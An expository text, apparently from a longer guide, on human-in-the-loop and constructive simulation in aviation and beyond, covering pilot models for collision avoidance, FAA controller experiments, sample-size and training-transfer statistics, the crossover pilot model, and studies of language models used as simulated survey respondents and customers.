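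In constructive simulations of collision avoidance, the weak point is the simulated pilot. The designers of TCAS assumed that a pilot responds after five seconds, while the designers of ACAS X drew the delay from a probability distribution. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, argue that the choice of pilot model is critical to evaluating the version of ACAS X for remotely piloted aircraft. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not correct a wrong assumption about the pilot.

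Virtual simulation can check that assumption. Rorie et al. (2023) put six helicopter pilots in a moving simulator to test ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft. The pilots flew 60 encounters over two days against recorded aircraft that approached from different angles. In a simulator without motion, Smith et al. (2023) found that pilots obeyed every avoidance instruction within the expected five seconds and had no near collisions.

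This is good evidence that pilots can respond in time, but weaker evidence that they will, because volunteers in a study of collision warnings expect to meet other aircraft. Airline crews in service obey less often. By one estimate from radar data, American crews followed only 41% of TCAS instructions to climb and 59% of instructions to descend. Some may have had good reason, since crews are allowed to decline an instruction if they can see the other aircraft and are sure of missing it. Finding no near collisions in a small study also proves little. If 300 independent encounters produce none, the true rate could still be as high as one in 100.

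Live testing of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, had two parts. In the first, the team flew 279 scripted encounters, using only those that kept the aircraft safely apart. These flights supplied data for checking the simulations and revealed several performance problems, but they could not show that the system prevents a collision in the most dangerous cases. In the second, airline pilots used the system for nine months on normal flights across the United States, which showed that the traffic alerts needed changes. That problem depends on real traffic and the patience of real crews. Live flying could not have measured the safety benefit, because airliners now collide in mid-air only about once in 650 million flight hours.

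The Washington accident raised a question that needs the same combination of methods. To limit nuisance alerts, TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, so the airliner's crew received none. Wagner reports that lowering this limit to 300 feet for ACAS Xa reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90% in simulation. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that a system using the positions other aircraft broadcast could have given a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. Neither figure shows what a crew would do with the extra warning while preparing to land. Finding out requires tests with pilots in a simulator, then normal flights to measure how often the new alerts distract crews unnecessarily.

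### Mixing real and simulated aircraft

The three kinds can also run together, in what the department calls a hybrid simulation. Real flight puts pilots under physical strain, while linked simulators let more pilots take part. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Poised to Get First T-7 Trainer Jet*, the commander of a T-7A squadron said he could fly four aircraft and link four simulators to the same scenario, although a simulator session "will never fully replace" a flight.

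Several air forces have tried this recently. In September 2025 Boeing fed data from a T-7A in flight to a ground simulator 130 miles away, according to Boeing's *Pilot training gets real with ground-sky connection* (2025). A year later the US Air Force linked a T-7A to two simulator cockpits. Airforce Technology's *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test* reports that the aircraft and simulators exchanged data, and that instructors could add simulated missiles, jamming and opposing aircraft. In November 2026, as OKDiario reports, Lockheed Martin announced that four F-35 simulators had flown a mission with six airborne F/A-18s.

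Such an exercise has to keep several things consistent for everyone:

- Time. A real aircraft can't pause or speed up, so the simulated forces must run in real time, although a constructive simulation on its own may run much faster.
- Position. A jet at 250 metres per second travels 50 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second. Simulators usually compensate by extrapolating from an aircraft's last reported position and speed until a new report arrives.
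- Surroundings. If a hill exists in one simulator's terrain and not in another's, one crew thinks it is hidden while the other can see it.
- Events. All participants need the same answer about whether a simulated missile hit its target.

Mixing live and simulated aircraft also requires information to travel in both directions. The 1998 glossary defines a "live entity" as an object that appears in the simulated battle but does not respond to simulated participants. Such an aircraft gives simulator pilots poor practice for a fight because it does not react to them. Even with a two-way link, pilots in real aircraft normally see simulated ones on their cockpit displays, so mixing the two suits long-range combat better than tasks that depend on looking out of the window.

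The department calls a contest between simulations a "fair fight" when differences in how the simulations perform affect the outcome much less than the participants' actions do. The simulated aircraft can still differ. If an F-35 simulator beats an F/A-18 simulator because the F-35 is harder to detect on radar, the fight is fair, since the real aircraft has the same advantage. The fight is unfair if the F/A-18 crew loses because its screen shows the enemy half a second late. Organisers can check for this by setting both simulators to represent the same aircraft and having the crews swap simulators. If the same simulator keeps winning regardless of which crew is using it, differences between the simulators are deciding the outcome.

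Holland and colleagues list other ways mixing fails. Systems built to different standards need complex and expensive translators, and performance can fall as more participants join. Uneven fidelity undermines trust in the exercise. Participants may also lose track of which aircraft are real, and a pilot who mistakes a real aircraft for a simulated one may not avoid it. The connection can also fail. According to Libertad Digital's *El pequeño hito del Ejército del Aire* (2026), a Spanish Eurofighter flew in formation with a simulated one in April 2026 after engineers had tested and adjusted the links on the ground, but the air force acknowledged that the connection was not yet fully robust.

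Poor validation can make training harmful, because people learn habits that fail in real operations. If a simulated enemy always breaks left, for example, pilots learn to wait for the left turn. Simulated teammates can also teach bad habits. In the Joint Simulation Environment, F-35 pilots have used touch-screen tablets to direct several simulated Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters. If the simulated aircraft obey more reliably than the real ones, pilots will learn to trust the real ones too much, so the simulation should run the aircraft's own control software as soon as it is available.

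## Running a simulation with human operators

ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation* gives two main purposes for having people take part in simulations, which are to train them and to evaluate a proposed design. A design study measures how operators work with the new system, while a training study has to measure what trainees can do afterwards on the real equipment. Design studies are more common in aviation research, and most follow a similar procedure.

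### Planning the runs

A study needs a question that a few weeks of runs can answer. In a study published in 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked whether three separately designed aids for air traffic controllers would interfere with one another at the same workstation. The User Request Evaluation Tool predicts conflicts between aircraft and replaces paper flight records, the Traffic Management Advisor schedules arrivals, and a data link sends pilots text messages in place of some radio calls. Randy Sollenberger and four co-authors describe the experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop Simulation Evaluating the Collocation of the User Request Evaluation Tool*.

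Researchers should write down the question and the measures before any operator uses the simulator, so that they cannot later choose whichever measure gives the most favorable result. Rutten and Buch (2023), in *Detailed Research and Test Activity Plan*, did this for a European study of airline crews about 20 months before the crews flew.

The operators should resemble the people who will use the system. The FAA recruited 12 working controllers with an average of 15 years' experience. Half came from centres that already used the prediction tool and half from centres that used the arrival scheduler. They worked in pairs, as they do on the job, with a radar controller talking to the pilots and a data controller managing flight information. A more varied group is easier to recruit, but its results are harder to interpret. *ATCion* (2026) tested visual aids for radio messages on 12 pilots whose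 hours in command ranged from none to 1,300, so a result for the whole group may not hold for either beginners or veterans.

The next step is to train the operators. The FAA's controllers practiced for 18 hours with the tools and on a fictional sector, or block of airspace, so none of them had the advantage of already knowing it.

Then the researchers write matched scenarios. The traffic has to be equally difficult for each version of the system, or the comparison is invalid, but it can't be identical because the operators will remember it. The FAA team wrote one 45-minute scenario with 81 aircraft and made the others from it by changing the aircraft's call signs and entry times.

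Each of the three tools could be on or off, which gave eight scenarios, and each pair worked through all of them. The order has to vary between pairs, or whichever condition comes last will benefit from practice. Six pairs are too few to put eight conditions in every position equally often. In the FAA's schedule, no pair began with the condition without tools, and on average it came slightly later than the middle, so practice may have made working without tools look a little easier than it was.

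After each run the operators fill in questionnaires, and at the end of the day the researchers ask them what happened and why. The experiment took six weeks and produced 36 hours of test traffic.

### Measuring performance, workload and awareness

No single measure is enough, because an operator can perform well while close to overload, or feel comfortable while missing something important.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
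|---|---|---|
| Performance | Count errors, instructions, delays or distance flown | Serious errors are rare |
| Expert rating | A qualified observer scores the run | Observers disagree |
| Workload during the run | The operator presses a number every few minutes | The prompt interrupts, and a busy operator may ignore it |
| Workload after the run | The operator fills in a questionnaire | It relies on memory |
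| Awareness questions | The simulation freezes and the operator answers questions about it | The questions show operators what to watch |
| Awareness self-rating | The operator scores their own understanding | People don't know what they have missed |

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, the operator rates each from 0 to 100, with poor performance scoring high, then picks the scale in each of the 15 possible pairs that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it is picked. Suppose a controller gives mental demand 80, physical demand 20, time pressure 70, performance 30, effort 60 and frustration 40. The plain average is 50. If the controller picks mental demand five times, time pressure four,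 effort three, performance two and frustration one, the weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the weighting, as the FAA did, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

The FAA also asked the controllers for a rating from 1 to 10 every five minutes during the run. They said this hardly interfered with their work, and frequent ratings can catch a short peak that a questionnaire afterwards would average out.

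Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Researchers can freeze the simulation to ask operators about these things and mark their answers right or wrong, but the freezes can break up the task. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025), pauses for such questions divided a 24-minute simulation into twelve pieces.

Counting errors can also be too lenient. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors from a British controllers' college graded two AI programs by the rules for human trainees. The programs always kept aircraft at least the minimum distance apart in the graded exercises, but the instructors still marked their safety unsatisfactory. Trainees must give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if a pilot is slow to respond or the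 wind changes, and the programs sometimes gave instructions that would work only if everything went to plan.

Expert judgement of this kind needs checking. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs. The instructors' agreement was 0.64, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. That is enough to separate strong runs from weak ones, though a single instructor's score could still be far off.

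### What the FAA found

The main problem was clutter on the data controller's screen, which occurred only when the prediction tool and the data link were both on. The prediction tool's list of aircraft then covered the message windows, and controllers rated the clutter much higher.

Each tool also had its expected effects. Radar controllers made about 10% fewer radio calls with the data link and 22% more speed changes with the arrival scheduler. Data controllers' workload tended to rise as tools were added, but most differences between combinations were not statistically significant. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow twice in 48 runs, which is too few cases to compare the tools on safety.

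Controllers rated their own awareness as very high throughout, but these ratings did not reveal a hazard. In the group discussions at the debriefing, controllers said that they often did not know which messages their partner had sent, because a text message makes no sound.

The controllers also rated the simulation's realism and gave the arrival scheduler the lowest mark, 4.2 out of 10. Its delays were too small and sometimes negative, so controllers sped aircraft up when in real operations they would usually slow them down. The extra speed changes are therefore weak evidence about the real tool. Five of the six pairs also chose to work without paper flight records, which probably made the condition without tools easier than it would be at many centres. The FAA recommended combining the tools' information on one display before putting all three into service. It based this advice on the clutter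 finding, which these flaws hardly affect.

### How many operators are enough

A small study can easily miss a real difference. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. They measure the effect in standard deviations, so if workload scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a medium effect of 0.5 is 10 points.

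When each person tries both versions, a study needs roughly 7.85 ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is the size of the effect. For *d* = 0.5 this gives 31, and a correction for small samples raises it to about 34. With two separate groups, the study needs about 128 people, 64 in each group, because the differences between people no longer cancel out.

When each person tries both versions, the sample size calculation uses the standard deviation of people's changes in score between versions. If people who score high on one version also score high on the other, the changes vary less and the study needs fewer people. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two scores, a study with about 15 people could detect the same 10-point difference. A pilot study can estimate the correlation.

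Few studies of qualified operators reach 34. The table shows what smaller ones can detect.

| People who try both versions | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.4 standard deviations |
| 9 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 0.9 |
| 34 | 0.5 |

The FAA had only six people in each position, so when it analysed data controllers separately, it could reliably detect only very large effects. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore didn't mean that the tools had no effect.

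Researchers who cannot find more operators can have each person do several runs in each condition, which reduces the noise in that person's score but does not make the group more representative. They can also pool results with other laboratories. A third option is to use ordinary volunteers on a simplified task, such as NASA's set of piloting exercises for non-pilots, but that will not show how an experienced controller would use a new tool.

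A small study is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a design flaw affects one operator in five, a study with 12 operators has a 93% chance of including at least one who runs into it. For a flaw that affects one in 100, the chance is 11%.

In the European project whose test plan Rutten and Buch wrote, one simulator experiment found no sign that grogginess after waking (sleep inertia) affected crews' performance when a rest period was cut short. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) nevertheless cites earlier research suggesting that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes.

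### Replacing a colleague with automation

Researchers have tested in two recent studies whether better automation would let one person do work that now takes two. In *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven controllers from Germany and Austria. The controllers worked in pairs with a conventional system, and alone with six support tools, such as one that highlights approaching conflicts. They worked each way with traffic at 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity, in varying order.

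Aircraft came too close seven times in the 11 runs with two controllers and never in the 14 runs with one. The share of time that controllers spent talking on the radio in heavy traffic fell from 22% to 2%. Lone controllers also answered the workload prompts faster, in 6.6 seconds on average compared with 8.3.

The lone controllers' apparent advantage is hard to interpret because several things changed at once. In the solo runs, every aircraft could receive the most common instructions by data link, and the people playing the pilots answered about as quickly as they would by voice, whereas real replies can take around two minutes. The researchers also told the pilots and neighbouring controllers not to correct mistakes, so errors were more frequent than in service. Controllers in pairs may have answered the prompts late because they were talking to each other. Questionnaires from the same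 trials suggested a slightly higher workload for people working alone. Hunger and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which describes it more fairly than their title does. Giving pairs the data link and support tools too would show how much of the gain came from the technology.

The European project tested a similar change in the cockpit for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under the proposal, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine airline crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew one scenario in which a passenger became seriously ill and one in which two hydraulic systems failed. The researchers varied the order.

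The lone pilot's median rating for mental demand was 3.0 out of 10 with the ill passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failures. Individual ratings in the hydraulic scenario ranged from 0 to 10, so the median is a poor guide to how any one pilot would cope. The pilots who returned from rest rated their awareness higher than those who had been flying throughout, with a median of 46.9 against 32.8. The pilots said instrument pages made it easy to catch up, but a returning pilot may also feel well informed because they don't know what they missed.

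The crews' behavior was more informative than their ratings. The returning pilot was supposed to wait 15 minutes before acting or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia. The researchers recorded the returning pilot breaking this rule in 11 of the 18 runs. Several pilots called the rule unrealistic, especially for a captain, who is responsible for the flight.

Both scenarios started with one pilot alone, so there was no two-pilot run for comparison. Rutten and colleagues therefore present the results as an indication of possible hazards, not as a measure of risk. EASA's project combined these results with other simulator runs, interviews, a survey and earlier research. According to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the project concluded that nobody could yet show that the arrangement was as safe as flying with two pilots.

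### How results can mislead

Operators improve with practice, whichever system they use. Varying the order of conditions spreads this benefit across them, but a controller who has just used a conflict warning may still look for conflicts differently once it is gone. A new tool can also look worse than it is if operators are still learning it. Hunger and colleagues gave controllers one day to learn an unfamiliar sector and two systems, and recommended more training in future trials. Plotting each person's scores in run order shows whether they were still improving.

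Volunteers who know researchers are watching tend to be careful and obliging. In the A350 study, some pilots said that on a real flight they would probably have waited longer before waking their colleague, since an interrupted rest disrupts the schedule and might force the aircraft to land early. From the second crew onwards, the researchers asked pilots to take that pressure into account. This made the decision more realistic, but the first crew had flown under different instructions. Records from normal service are the best check on such behaviour. Radar data, for example, showed that airline crews follow collision warnings less often than volunteers in a simulator do.

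Emergencies are much more common in simulators than in service, so participants tend to expect them. The A350 crews knew beforehand that something would cut the rest period short. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, some participants were allowed to sleep while the car drove itself, but they knew they might have to take over. Response times from such studies are probably closer to the best case than to the typical one. Researchers can hide an emergency among many uneventful runs, but each participant can be surprised only once, so a fair test of surprise needs many people. Hunger and colleagues took a simpler precaution. They gave most scripted events a time window instead of a fixed aircraft, which made the events harder to recognise on a later run.

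Simulator sickness is a form of motion sickness that arises when what people see doesn't match what their bodies feel. It can distort results because people who feel ill may drive or fly more gently to avoid making it worse, and those who feel worst drop out, leaving an unusually tolerant group. Researchers should ask about symptoms before and after each run, keep runs short, and report how many people dropped out of each condition.

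### Whether training carries over

A training simulator is meant to improve performance on the real task, and the effect of training on that performance is called transfer. In the usual test of transfer, one group of trainees uses the simulator before flying a real aircraft, while another group trains only in the aircraft. Both groups continue until they reach the same standard, and the instructors who judge them should not know who used the simulator.

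The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of aircraft hours saved divided by the number of simulator hours spent. If four simulator hours cut the aircraft hours needed from 10 to 7, the ratio is (10 − 7) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so each hour in the simulator saves 45 minutes of flying. A simulator saves money when its hourly cost is less than the ratio multiplied by the aircraft's hourly cost. If an F-35A costs $47,000 an hour to fly and the ratio is 0.75, the simulator breaks even at $35,250 an hour.

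Orlansky and String (1977), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Flight Simulators for Military Training*, collected measured ratios ranging from −0.4 to 1.9, with a median a little under 0.5. A negative ratio means that trainees who had used the simulator needed more flying than those who had not, usually because they had to unlearn something. A ratio above 1 is possible because a simulator can repeat a landing immediately, while a real aircraft has to fly round again.

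The ratio also depends on how long people train. Povenmire and Roscoe (1973), in *Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, gave student pilots 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a simple simulator before they learned to fly a light aircraft.

| Simulator hours | Aircraft hours needed | Ratio overall | Aircraft hours saved by each extra simulator hour |
|---|---|---|---|
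| 0 | 45.4 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 38.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 37.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A school that looked only at the overall ratio of 0.7 might buy the last four simulator hours, although together they saved less than one hour of flying. The last column is the one to use when deciding how much simulator time to provide.

There is only weak evidence that more realistic simulators train people better. *Flight Simulator Training Effectiveness* (Hays, Jacobs and colleagues, 1992) combined earlier experiments and found that adding simulator training to flying helped jet pilots, but that moving the cockpit added little. *Training Effectiveness of Whole Body Flight Simulator Motion* (De Winter, Dodou and Mulder, 2012) found a moderate benefit from motion overall. Motion helped beginners who were learning to correct disturbances, but not experienced pilots practising manoeuvres. Similarly,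 in medical training, *The Minimal Relationship Between Simulation Fidelity and Transfer of Learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) found that both simple and elaborate simulators were better than no simulator, but the elaborate ones were on average only 1% to 2% better than the simple ones.

Many of these experiments were small, so they could have missed modest benefits. The case for motion is stronger when the task depends on feeling the aircraft move, such as noticing a sudden engine failure before the instruments make it obvious. For emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air, researchers often use a more advanced simulator in place of the aircraft. This shows transfer between simulators, but leaves transfer to the aircraft uncertain.

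Realism is most useful in the cues and responses that the task depends on. A trainee learning a checklist may need only a photograph of the cockpit with the switches in the right places. A controller learning to manage arrivals needs realistic delays, which the FAA's otherwise convincing simulator did not reproduce accurately.

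## Replacing the operator with a model of a person

Few studies can recruit even 34 qualified operators, and nobody can recruit enough to fly a billion encounters. A model of a person removes both limits because it can run all night and repeat an encounter exactly. Constructive simulation, in which simulated people operate simulated equipment, depends on such models. A model may resemble people closely in one respect and poorly in another, so the designer has to know which respect matters.

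### The mathematical pilot

The best-known mathematical pilot is the crossover model of Duane McRuer, an American control engineer. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, build it from simple trials in which a subject watched an error on a screen and tried to cancel it with a small stick, while a computer simulated different vehicles. When the stick set the vehicle's speed, the subject's movements were nearly a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. When the stick set the vehicle's acceleration, the subject responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds. The subject adapted to each vehicle in a way that kept the combined behavior of person and vehicle much the same.

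The model describes this combination:

*P* × *V* ≈ (*K* ÷ *jω*) × *e*^(−*jωτ*)

- *P* and *V* stand for the pilot and the vehicle. Each specifies how much it enlarges or shrinks a steady wave and how far it shifts the wave in time.
- *ω* is the frequency of the wave in radians per second. A full cycle is about 6.3 radians, so a wave at 4 radians per second repeats every 1.6 seconds.
- *j* is the square root of −1. Dividing by it represents a lag of a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees.
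- *K* is the gain, which measures how strongly pilot and vehicle together respond to an error.
- *τ* is the effective time delay, which includes the pilot's reaction time and the lag of the muscles. The term *e*^(−*jωτ*) applies this delay to the wave.

The response weakens as the frequency rises. At the crossover frequency, where *ω* equals *K*, the response is as large as the error. The pilot corrects slower errors well but barely corrects faster ones. The formula is most accurate near the crossover frequency, which is also where a loop is likely to become unstable.

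A correction should oppose the error. If it arrives half a cycle (180 degrees) late, it pushes in the same direction as the error, and at the crossover frequency it is just strong enough to keep an oscillation going. The phase margin is how much more lag at that frequency would cause this. Dividing by *jω* accounts for 90 of the 180 degrees and the delay accounts for *K* × *τ* radians, so the phase margin is 90 degrees minus *K* × *τ* converted to degrees.

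Suppose a pilot has a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.2 seconds, which is within the typical range of 0.1 to 0.25 given in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture. The delay uses up 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or 46 degrees, which leaves a margin of 44 degrees. If a slow display or network link adds 0.15 seconds, the delay uses up 4 × 0.35 = 1.4 radians, or 80 degrees, and the margin falls to about 10 degrees. *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls the extra delay that would make the loop unstable the delay margin. It equals the original margin divided by the crossover frequency, which here is 0.19 seconds, so the added 0.15 seconds uses up more than three quarters of it.

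With the original delay, each swing of the nose after a bump is less than a tenth as large as the one before, so the pilot would hardly notice the swings. With the added delay, the nose would keep swinging past the point she wants. Each swing is about 70% as large as the last, and the swings come about every 1.5 seconds. Trying harder makes them worse, a problem known as pilot-induced oscillation. If she responds half as strongly, the margin recovers to 50 degrees, but McRuer and Krendel's approximation for slowly changing targets predicts that her typical error doubles.

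A designer can therefore set a limit on display delay before anyone flies, then put a pilot in the simulator to check it, as Smith advised in 1967. The model does not account for a pilot who looks away or misreads the display. McRuer and Krendel also warn that a fitted description is valid only for the situation in which it was measured. Later researchers have built pilot models that adapt when the aircraft's behaviour changes, and *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) reports an experimental test of one.

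### Simulated forces and cognitive models

Steering equations do not model decisions such as whether to attack or retreat. For these, military simulations use computer-generated forces, which are simulated units that act without a person controlling each one. The simplest kind follow rules written by experts. For example, an enemy fighter might patrol until its radar detects an aircraft within 60 kilometres, then turn towards it, fire at 30 kilometres and turn away if its missile warning sounds. In semi-automated forces, a person gives general orders and the software handles the details, so one officer can run a battalion.

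Rules are easy to inspect and change, but they cover only situations that somebody foresaw. Experienced pilots can tell whether a simulated enemy pilot's manoeuvres look plausible. They are less able to tell whether it makes mistakes as often as a real pilot, so developers also need to compare its behaviour with recordings of human pilots.

Cognitive models represent the mental steps behind a decision. ACT-R, a widely used example, treats thinking as a series of steps of about 50 milliseconds each and includes a memory that can fail. It can therefore predict how long a task will take and where someone might forget something.

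Language models don't have human memory limits by default. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), every model tested recalled lists of up to 20 digits perfectly, while people recalled 6.88 digits on average. Telling the models to imitate people made little consistent difference, but adding a separate program that restricted their memory made the results more human. A designer who wants a simulated air traffic controller to forget things as people do probably has to add similar restrictions.

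### Language models as survey respondents

Researchers can ask a language model to answer a survey as a person of a given age, sex and political party. To make a "digital twin", they also give the model a particular person's earlier answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans, each based on more than 500 answers. The people and their twins took part in 19 new studies that measured 164 outcomes.

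The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' average answers were off by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error you would expect from asking only ten people. The twins also tended to answer factual questions perfectly, unlike the people they modeled. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem.

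Even a twin that reproduces an average may provide no useful information about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,058 people with their twins on 12 classic effects from behavioural research. The twins came close on framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins. But the twins reversed the sunk-cost effect, the tendency for money already spent to influence a decision.

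Wang and colleagues also calculated how many human participants the twins could replace. At best, twins reduce the variance of an estimate by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between a person's and a twin's departures from their group averages. The highest correlation among the 12 effects was 0.26, which would make a study of 1,000 people as precise as one of about 1,072. At the median correlation, 0.028, the gain would be equivalent to adding less than one person. Both teams drew their participants from the same panel, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

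In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used different data and simpler descriptions of people. They tested four models on an American survey and on a survey of values in 63 countries, and compared them with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics. On the American questions, the table predicted 59% of individual answers correctly, and no model did better. On the international questions, the table got 39% right, while the models got 17% to 25% when asked for a single answer.

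The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The simulated answers can still vary too little overall, because two simulated conservatives agree with each other far more than two real ones do. A marketing team that used these answers to find the most interested group of customers would have picked the wrong group at least half the time. The models did much better when asked to estimate the percentage of a group that would choose each answer.

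The strongest evidence in favour of simulated participants also concerns groups. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the results of 70 American survey experiments with 105,165 participants. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions, and remained accurate for unpublished studies. This does not contradict the 0.20 for digital twins, because predicting which message will persuade more people on average is a different and apparently easier task than predicting who will be persuaded.

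### Simulated customers

Developers use language models in a similar way to test chatbots. In the τ-bench benchmark, an AI agent handles requests for an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight, while a second model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks, and compared the results with those of 31 simulated customers.

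The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer and in up to 77.8% when a model did. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of those models.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to supply all the relevant details at once and to accept the agent's errors politely, whereas people complained. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this by describing the human habits in the simulator's instructions. Some behaviour became more realistic, but the overall match with human behaviour got worse. The people in the study were playing a part themselves, and real customers with their own money at stake may be even more impatient.

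A language model that rated the same conversations gave higher ratings than the people who had taken part, especially for how human the agent seemed. This is a concern for developers who use AI ratings in place of human ones during training. The benchmark's automatic score was also a poor guide, since people judged about 70% of its "failed" conversations to be successful.

People make mistakes that simulated customers rarely make. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran some of the same shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. In 28 of the 45 failed conversations they examined with people, the customer alone caused the failure, often through a misunderstanding or by following only part of the instructions. The same was true of 18 of the 45 failures they examined with simulated customers. The samples are small, and the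 researchers judged the causes themselves, but the difference suggests that a developer who tests only on simulated customers will spend too little effort on helping confused people.

The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Simulated success rates were off by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second.

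A language model can also play a trainee's opponent in a negotiation or war game and respond to moves that no programmer foresaw. If it gives way as readily as these simulated customers do, trainees will learn tactics that fail against people.

### Checking the substitute

A designer can check a model of a person in five steps.

1. Decide which feature of human behaviour the decision depends on, such as the average, the spread, the worst cases or the ranking of two designs.
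2. Measure that feature in people doing the same task, and keep some of the results out of the model's construction.
3. Compare the model with a good match and with a trivial one. Zhou and colleagues scored groups of people against each other at 92.7 out of 100 and their best simulator at 76.0. In Peng and colleagues' study, twins were 75% accurate, which sounds high until one learns that random answers scored 63% and a model with no information about the person scored 73%.
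4. Change the situation in a way the model has not met, and see whether people and the model respond alike.
5. Repeat the check when the task, the population or the underlying model changes.

Too little variation in a model of a person is most harmful when a decision depends on rare events. Suppose pilots take five seconds on average to respond to a warning, with a standard deviation of two seconds, and a response after nine seconds is too late. If the times follow a bell curve, about 2,300 pilots in 100,000 respond too late. A model with the same average and a standard deviation of one second predicts about 3 in 100,000. Comparing the averages would not reveal the error. To check the rare cases directly, the designer needs records from normal service or a very large number of trials.

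A model can also replace people only in part. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a system in which a participant's digital twin answers a question when the model's confidence exceeds 75%, and the participant answers otherwise. The twin answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of about one point on a seven-point scale. Judging whether that is good enough requires comparing it with the error of a simple guess.

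### When a person is still needed

As a rule, a model of a person is enough where researchers have already measured how people behave in the situation, but a designer needs a real person when that behaviour is what the designer wants to find out. The crossover model can predict that a slow display will reduce the phase margin to 10 degrees because researchers have measured pilots' gains and delays. It can't predict whether a particular crew would ease off, fight the aircraft or switch on the autopilot. Similarly, the designers of the collision-warning simulations assumed that pilots would follow instructions, but radar data later showed that many did not.

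Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test of digital twins, which are models of individual people. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected, in a well-known published experiment but failed to reproduce one in a newly designed experiment. They had probably learned the published result from their training data, so they succeeded where a new study was least needed. Researchers seldom check whether a model's success extends to new experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies in which only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested a model's predictions on new scenarios.

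That study is also the best argument against the rule, because GPT-4 predicted results that nobody had yet published. However, the experiments were all American survey experiments, and researchers have measured behaviour in thousands of similar ones. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues found in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that training a model on 2.9 million answers from earlier experiments improved its predictions for studies it had not seen. "The situation" in the rule can therefore include situations similar to those researchers have measured, at least for average effects.

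A model may fail to reproduce an effect that has already been measured in people. Researchers have studied the sunk-cost effect for decades, yet the twins predicted it in the wrong direction. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), the largest version of Qwen reproduced seven of nine published experiments on business decisions. Nearly all the models failed to reproduce at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects what customers buy, and only comparison with the human results showed which predictions were wrong.

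Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare many versions of a chatbot, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, and reporting whether the versions rank in the same order. This works for narrowing ten versions to two. A company that wants to know how often angry customers give up needs to observe real customers from the start.

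## Using human judgement to train a machine-learning model

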